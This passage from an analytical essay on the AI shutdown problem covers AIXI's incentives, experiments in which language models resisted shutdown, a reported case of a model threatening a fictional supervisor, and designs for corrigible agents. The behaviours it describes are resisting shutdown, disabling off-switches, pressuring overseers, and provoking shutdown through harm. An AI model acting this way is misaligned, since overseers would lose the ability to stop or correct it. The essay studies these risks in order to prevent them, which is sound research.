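However, under $E$, AIXI has good reason to protect everything else. The table compares $E$ with $D$, in which AIXI loses control when the processor stops. It assumes that the robot has 100 steps left, with a reward of 0.2 per step, and can get no reward without its arm.

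| What the supervisor does | Cost to the robot if it believes $E$ | Cost if it believes $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts power to the processor alone | 0 | 20 |
| Cuts the cable to the arm | 20 | 20 |
| Stops the reward signal | 20 | 20 |

An ordinary off-switch cuts power to the whole robot, including the arm and the camera, so AIXI can expect a loss under either hypothesis. It protects these parts because they carry its actions, percepts and rewards, as it would protect a valuable tool, and it doesn't have to regard them as its body to do so. The reward signal also brings it into conflict with the supervisor, who can withhold the reward as well as raise it. A robot that had gained control of the signal and set it to the maximum would have even more to lose.

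Even where AIXI is indifferent to the switch, it has no reason to keep the switch working. If a switch on the processor's power supply blocked a small reward, a robot that believed $E$ would lose nothing by wrecking the switch.

The indifference may also be temporary. If $D$ has 10 per cent of the weight, keeping the processor powered is worth 2. The partial faults from which AIXI would learn to avoid the anvil also increase that weight. A designer who relies on dualism for safety therefore has to keep the robot ignorant of both the danger from the anvil and the danger of losing power.

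The designer's hope is most justified for a switch that freezes the whole robot and later restarts it, since AIXI loses nothing from a pause if the rewards afterwards are as good as before. But permanent shutdown can deprive AIXI of all its later rewards under any hypothesis that connects the switch to the camera, the arm or the reward.

### Shutdown tests on language models

A language model that reads a message about its own shutdown can represent the event, unlike an AIXI that is certain of $E$. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model treats shutdown as something to avoid. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Palisade Research, an AI safety company, published a study in September 2025 in which several models resisted shutdown.

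Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, which each model requested one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

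Thorstad doesn't find these rates surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Explicit instructions greatly reduced resistance in some models. When the user's message told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of trials when told to shut down even if this interfered with the current task, and in 2 per cent when told to give shutdown priority over any other instruction.

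Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the resistance to conflicting instructions. The user wants the model to solve the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing them, without saying which matters more. DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 trials per condition. They used a stricter standard than Palisade's, counting any action except immediately making the request that triggered the shutdown as a failure to comply.

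| Condition | Trials in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in 500 trials each. The team then examined the reasoning Gemini wrote before acting. In 33 per cent of the failures under the original instructions, and 89 per cent of the smaller number after an advance instruction to comply, this reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One of the team compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game may assume that this is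 part of the puzzle.

Palisade did not accept that unclear instructions fully explain the resistance. It called its wording "unambiguous" and said that robust explanations were still lacking, according to The Week's *AI models may be developing a 'survival drive'*. It had also tried clearer instructions, in different positions in the prompt, without eliminating the resistance completely. DeepMind tested Palisade's clarified prompts and found them less effective than its own. DeepMind concluded that behaviour in this test depends too much on wording to reveal a mild preference for survival, if one exists.

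DeepMind's explanation is persuasive for the models it tested, but these did not include Grok 4, the model whose resistance persisted most after Palisade's clarifications. Perfect compliance in 1,000 trials is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. DeepMind acknowledges that resistance might reappear in a larger sample or a modified test. A one-week replication by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, used Palisade's less strict standard. It left open whether resistance could return under DeepMind's instructions if no obvious ambiguity were added.

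Commenters on DeepMind's post debated what counts as self-preservation. One reader argued that the models had followed Omohundro's logic, in which staying on helps to finish the task, although clear instructions can outweigh this. A member of the DeepMind team agreed that the results fitted this "narrow" form of instrumental reasoning, tied to the task in hand, but saw no evidence of a general tendency to survive regardless of the task. The reader replied that a system that works out afresh in every conversation that it should stay on is about as dangerous as one with a lasting drive to survive. The DeepMind researcher thought the distinction mattered because people who can set a model's goal in each conversation can also tell it that shutdown comes first.

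The robot with 100 steps left has only the narrow form, and that is enough to make it protect itself from both the anvil and the switch. DeepMind's last condition fits this account too. Shutdown can't interfere with a task the model has already finished, so full compliance also follows from Omohundro's argument. The result is evidence against a strong wish to survive for its own sake, but not against self-preservation as a means to an end.

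Other experiments are harder to explain as attempts to finish a task. Thorstad describes one by Lynch and colleagues in which Claude 4 threatened a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. A reader of DeepMind's post pointed out that models in these experiments seemed to resist even when nobody had given them a specific goal. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* discusses findings that models also protect other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. A wish for their own survival doesn't directly explain this, since the model that resists is not the one facing shutdown.

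In June 2026, Thorstad accepted that the tests show resistance in some systems and situations, but thought they provide little evidence about catastrophic situations. Palisade used a single task in which continued operation did no harm, and most of the resistance that remained after it clarified the instructions came from one of the thirteen models. His caution is reasonable, but the rates for o3 and GPT-5 before that clarification still show how readily a capable model can put an unfinished task ahead of a shutdown when its instructions leave the priority unclear.

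To help identify why models resist shutdown, researchers could keep Palisade's original instructions but add that another model will finish the maths problems. This should greatly reduce resistance aimed only at getting the problems solved, but not resistance aimed at self-preservation. DeepMind did tell models that a newer one would replace them, but always with the instruction that shutdown takes priority, so their compliance does not distinguish between the two explanations.

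## Avoiding accidents without resisting shutdown

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal agent will not switch itself off when continuing has a strictly higher expected value. A designer who wants a robot to avoid anvils without resisting its supervisor therefore has to make it treat accidents and shutdown differently. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem requires the agent to shut down on request when its actions would lead to catastrophe, not to try to prevent such a request, and to pursue its goals competently the rest of the time. Competence includes avoiding accidents, because a robot can't pursue its goals well if it lets a falling anvil crush its processor.

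### Agents that want to stop

One way to remove the resistance is to make shutdown attractive. An agent with negative rewards seeks its own death, and Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a tripwire, a mechanism that disables an AI once it becomes dangerous. Other tripwires need a condition that the agent must not violate, and a sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way around it. This one needs no such condition, because the agent destroys itself once it is competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence.

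This robot drops the anvil on itself as soon as it understands what anvils do. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) objects that an agent that seeks shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of doing its tasks. Martin and colleagues add that a suicidal agent is a safety risk, since someone has to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

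The tripwire also depends on how the agent imagines its end. Suppose a robot earns −0.8 per step on a scale from −1 to 0. Under hypothesis $F$, its percepts stop when the anvil breaks the processor, which is worth 0, a gain of 0.8 per step. Under $D$, the percepts continue but its actions have no effect, and it might receive the lowest reward, −1, for ever. That is a loss of 0.2. If its other hypotheses predict no change, the robot drops the anvil only when

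$$0.8\,w_F>0.2\,w_D$$

so $F$ needs more than a quarter of the weight of $D$. If the program for $F$ is three bits longer, the tripwire never fires. A robot that expects the same darkness after someone switches it off will resist the switch too, in spite of its negative rewards.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose a way to get useful work from an agent whose only final goal is shutdown. They place it in an "unfriendly environment", where it cannot reach that goal unless it does what people ask or develops a dangerous ability. If the designers worry about hacking, they lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open it in return for completed tasks. An AI that learns to hack will use its skill on the safe rather than on people. If a robot must not escape from a locked room, the designers put the button on the other side of the door.

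Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already pointed out in *Corrigibility* that agents that want people to press their shutdown button might do harm on purpose to provoke it. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 to the robot and loses 1 per cent of its value with each step of delay. A ten-step task followed by shutdown is worth about 0.90. If smashing crockery for two steps would make the supervisor shut the robot down, that is worth about 0.98, so the robot smashes the crockery. Goldstein and Robinson propose a slow shutdown, in which people cut the AI's computing power to a level too low for further manipulation without switching it off completely. If this takes 100 steps, misbehaving is worth only about 0.36, so the robot does its job.

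An anvil within reach is worth 0.99 to the robot. Dropping the anvil on itself would stop its computing, which meets one of the definitions of shutdown that Goldstein and Robinson suggest, so the robot does it at once. The designer therefore has to keep the robot away from anvils, cliffs and anything else that could break it, which is much harder than hiding a shutdown button.

Goldstein and Robinson regard an early shutdown as a safe failure that designers can learn from. They worry more about an AI that identifies with all its copies and tries to destroy the world to make sure every copy is off. They also concede that the AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes a variant in which the AI's primary goal is to be shut down, and it does the useful task as a fallback if it can't shut itself down. Conitzer warns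 that such an AI might first release other powerful AI systems to make sure it gets shut down.

According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent that confuses steps towards shutdown with shutdown itself may reward itself for the steps and refuse to shut down so that it can keep taking them.

### Compensation for a press of the button

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator, unless its designers can make it indifferent.

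Soares and colleagues analyse this idea for an agent with a shutdown button. As long as nobody presses the button, the agent pursues an ordinary utility function $U_N$. After a press it pursues $U_S$, which rewards shutting down. If $U_S$ pays too little, the agent will try to prevent a press, and if it pays too much, the agent will try to cause one. To balance the two, the designer adds a correction to $U_S$ that depends on the agent's earlier action $a$:

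$$f(a)=\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{no press};\,a]-\mathbb E[U_S\mid\text{press};\,a]$$

The agent now expects the same total whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it shuts down after a press and won't give up any of that total to change the probability of a press. Before a press, it acts exactly like an agent that believes nobody will press the button.

Suppose the robot has 100 steps left and a future worth 20. If there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will press the shutdown button, it expects 20 if it leaves the button alone, because it is compensated for a press, and 19 if it spends 1 on tampering. It is not compensated for a falling anvil. If there is a 30 per cent chance of one hitting it, it expects 14 if it stays where it is and 18 if it spends 1 on moving away, which lowers the chance to 5 per cent. It therefore leaves the button alone and moves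 away from the anvil, which is what the designer wanted.

However, the compensation covers only shutdown by the button. If the button jams and the supervisor comes to cut the power cable, the robot will treat the supervisor as a danger to itself, just as it would an anvil.

The robot also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery and won't accept any inconvenience to make the machinery obey shutdown commands. Similarly, if an anvil were about to crush only the receiver for the stop signal, the robot would not give up any reward to save it.

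A stranger fault affects how the robot deals with accidents. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected value is 5. But the agent can also build a small arm that presses its own button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent values its future at 10.

An anvil can take the place of the coin. Suppose the robot can build an arm that presses its button whenever the anvil starts to fall, and that building it lowers the plan's value by 0.5. The anvil stays up in every future without a press, so the robot values this plan at 19.5, compared with only 18 for moving to another bench. It builds the arm and stays under the anvil, and three times in ten it shuts down just before the anvil crushes it. This is the same kind of error as planning as if survival were certain, except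 that the robot ignores only the futures in which someone or something presses its button.

Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might correct this. The agent would work out what would happen if nobody pressed the button, without treating the lack of a press as evidence that the anvil had stayed up. The arm would then be worth 13.5, and the robot would move. They expect the agent's neglect of its shutdown mechanism to be harder to fix. Goldstein and Robinson object on more practical grounds that training an AI to balance two goals so precisely would be considerably harder than training it to seek shutdown.

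### Why interruptions don't teach Q-learning to avoid them

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), study learning agents that people repeatedly interrupt. In their opening example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human quickly shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The interruptions make going outside less rewarding, so the robot may learn to stay indoors.

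Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy and not as part of its task. If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the policy that people impose on it, the robot follows

$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h)+\big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

where $I(h)$ is the chance that the history $h$ calls for an interruption and $\theta_t$ is a limit that rises slowly towards 1, so that early interruptions leave room for exploration. The agent is safely interruptible if $\pi$ still approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

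In a small test case, a robot in one room can stay and earn 0.9 per step, or go to a second room and earn 1 per step, including the step on which it goes. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's, so staying is worth 1.8 in total and going is worth 2. If a supervisor forces the robot back from the second room half the time, and the robot earns 0 on each step when this happens, the value of going falls to 1.6, below the value of staying.

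Sarsa learns from the actions the robot carries out, so it arrives at the lower figure and the robot stays in the first room. Q-learning still arrives at 2, because its estimate for going depends only on the immediate reward and the estimate for the *best* action in the second room. When the supervisor forces the robot to take a different action there, the reward of 0 lowers only the estimate for the forced action. The estimate for the best action doesn't change, so neither does the estimate for going, and the robot keeps entering the second room, where the supervisor can keep forcing it out. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this way, and that a small change gives Sarsa the same property.

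But for the same reason that it drinks the whisky, Q-learning would not avoid an anvil that scrambled its program if a competent agent could still earn good rewards afterward. It could learn to avoid an anvil that ended all reward regardless of its later actions, but only after experiencing the accident.

The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which rules out both permanent destruction and permanent shutdown. If a training program records a shutdown as the end of all reward, a Q-learning agent will learn to avoid it like any other bad outcome.

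Orseau and Armstrong prove a similar result for an uncomputable agent that learns to act well in every computable deterministic environment. It explores in bursts of random actions, and the bursts become rarer but longer over time. Like other agents that never stop exploring, it would eventually drop an anvil on itself if one stayed within reach.

Ignoring interruptions can also cause accidents. If a supervisor switches a robot off at two every morning, the robot should put down whatever it is carrying beforehand. A robot that plans as if nobody will interrupt it may be holding an anvil over its own processor when the supervisor switches it off. Orseau and Armstrong think that scheduled interruptions may require a completely different solution.

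### No preference between long and short lives

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent would rather make five paperclips than four before a noon shutdown, but it has no preference between either of these lives and any life that ends at one o'clock. Designers produce this lack of preference by training the agent to choose at random between lives of different lengths. A 2026 follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applies the training to reinforcement learners and language models.

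An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would be no good. In response to this worry, Thornley argues that a competent agent is never certain when its life will end, so both options are gambles over the same possible lifespans. He compares the agent to a customer in an ice cream shop where a wheel decides the flavour. A customer with no preference between the flavours won't bribe the staff to make one more likely. Similarly, an agent with no preference between lifespans won't give anything up to make one more likely. Thornley calls this property Neutrality.

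In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown and make one paperclip now, or resist and make none. If it survives to the next step, it makes two more either way. Resisting raises its chance of surviving from 10 to 90 per cent and its expected total from 1.2 to 1.8 paperclips, so an ordinary maximiser resists. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each possible lifespan. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting in both cases, 1 rather than 0 if its life is short and 3 rather than 2 if it is long, so it allows shutdown.

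The argument works whenever resistance uses up resources the agent could have put toward its goal, and Thornley thinks it almost always does. One exception is an agent that happens to build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button, so he recommends having several buttons. A second exception is an agent that would take successful resistance as evidence of its own power. If it expects 10 paperclips after surviving that way, allowing shutdown is no longer at least as good as resisting for every length. Thornley answers that succeeding with very little effort would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt, which would almost certainly fail.

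So that the agent can also make long-term investments, Thornley derives a stronger rule. For each length $l$, the agent works out the expected utility $u_l$ of an option, given that its life has that length. It then adds up the results without weighting them by their probabilities:

$$\sum_l u_l(X_l)$$

An agent that follows this rule acts as if it could not influence when its life ends. Thornley points out that it also won't give up reward to bring about its own shutdown, so it has no reason to seek out an anvil. The problem is harder when dropping the anvil earns a bonus. Suppose a robot will last either one step or two. It earns 0.8 per step, or 1 for a step on which it drops the anvil, but dropping it on the first step makes a second step very unlikely.

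| Option | Total if life lasts one step | Total if life lasts two steps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the anvil alone | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Drop it, and any survivor is unharmed | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Drop it, and any survivor can no longer work | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the anvil either kills the robot or misses it, dropping it is better for both a short life and a long one, so Neutrality requires the robot to drop it regardless of the risk of death. If surviving would leave the robot crippled, it doesn't drop the anvil. The robot therefore takes care to avoid injuries it might have to live with, but not to avoid being killed outright. It would also stay on the bench under a loose anvil if moving had any downside and a near miss would do no harm.

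This result depends on counting destruction as the end of the robot's life. A designer could instead measure a life up to when the supervisor presses the button, and count any steps after an accident as part of that life but with no reward. A crushed robot then has the same two-step life as before, but earns 1 in total instead of 1.6. The robot leaves the anvil alone and still doesn't resist the button. Thornley's proposal allows almost any preferences between lives of equal length, so it allows the robot to prefer leaving the anvil alone.

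The robot would have to learn to distinguish accidents from shutdowns in training, though, and it has no reason to if both just end the episode. Researchers could test this by inserting either a shutdown or an accident into the same run and making the two equally hard to avoid. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn any trajectory into a shutdown test, which could provide the shutdown half of the comparison.

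### Deferring to a supervisor

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot a reason to accept shutdown that does not apply to anvils. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the robot tries to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the plan's value to the human is $U$ and switching off is worth 0, a rational human allows the plan only when $U$ is positive. Waiting is then worth

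$$\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]$$

which is never less than the value of acting at once or of switching off.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 1, while waiting for a rational human to decide is worth 7. If the human makes the wrong decision one time in five, waiting is still worth 4.4. But if the robot is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting for the same human only about 7.9, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch.

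*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms both parts of this result. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human is less rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The right amount of uncertainty is hard to find. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty defers so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful.

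When a human reaches for the off switch, the robot learns something about what the human wants. It learns nothing of the kind from a falling anvil, so it can step out of the anvil's way to stay in working order and still let the human stop it. A supervisor who comes to cut the power cable also reveals what they want, so the robot defers to them even though they aren't using the off switch. If the robot wrongly believes that dropping an anvil on its processor would be useful, it can propose the experiment and the supervisor can refuse. This protects the robot only if a supervisor is there to ask and understands the danger.

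Soares and colleagues object that uncertainty doesn't help if the designers have misdescribed what the robot is uncertain about. They imagine an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Even with a well-described goal, the robot defers less as it learns more. Once it is sure that the supervisor is making a mistake by shutting it down, it treats the shutdown like any other accident and tries to prevent it.

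None of these designs corrects AIXI's belief in $E$, the hypothesis that it will keep control of its arm after the anvil crushes its processor. The table compares them for an agent that already knows what an anvil would do.

| Design | Does it avoid the anvil? | Does it allow shutdown? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative rewards | No | Yes, if it expects shutdown to end its percepts | It stops instead of working |
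| Shutdown as the only goal | Only if no anvil is within reach | Yes | It may do harm to get people to switch it off |
| Utility indifference | Usually, but it may rig its button instead | Yes, by the button | It won't pay to keep the button working |
| Safe interruptibility (Q-learning) | Only if it has learned that reward ends whatever it does | Yes, for temporary interruptions | The proof excludes permanent harm |
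| No preference between lengths of life | Only if survivors suffer, or if accidents don't count as shutdown | Yes, if resisting costs anything | It may ignore the risk of a clean kill |
| Uncertainty about the goal | Yes | Yes, while it is unsure enough | It defers less as it becomes more certain |
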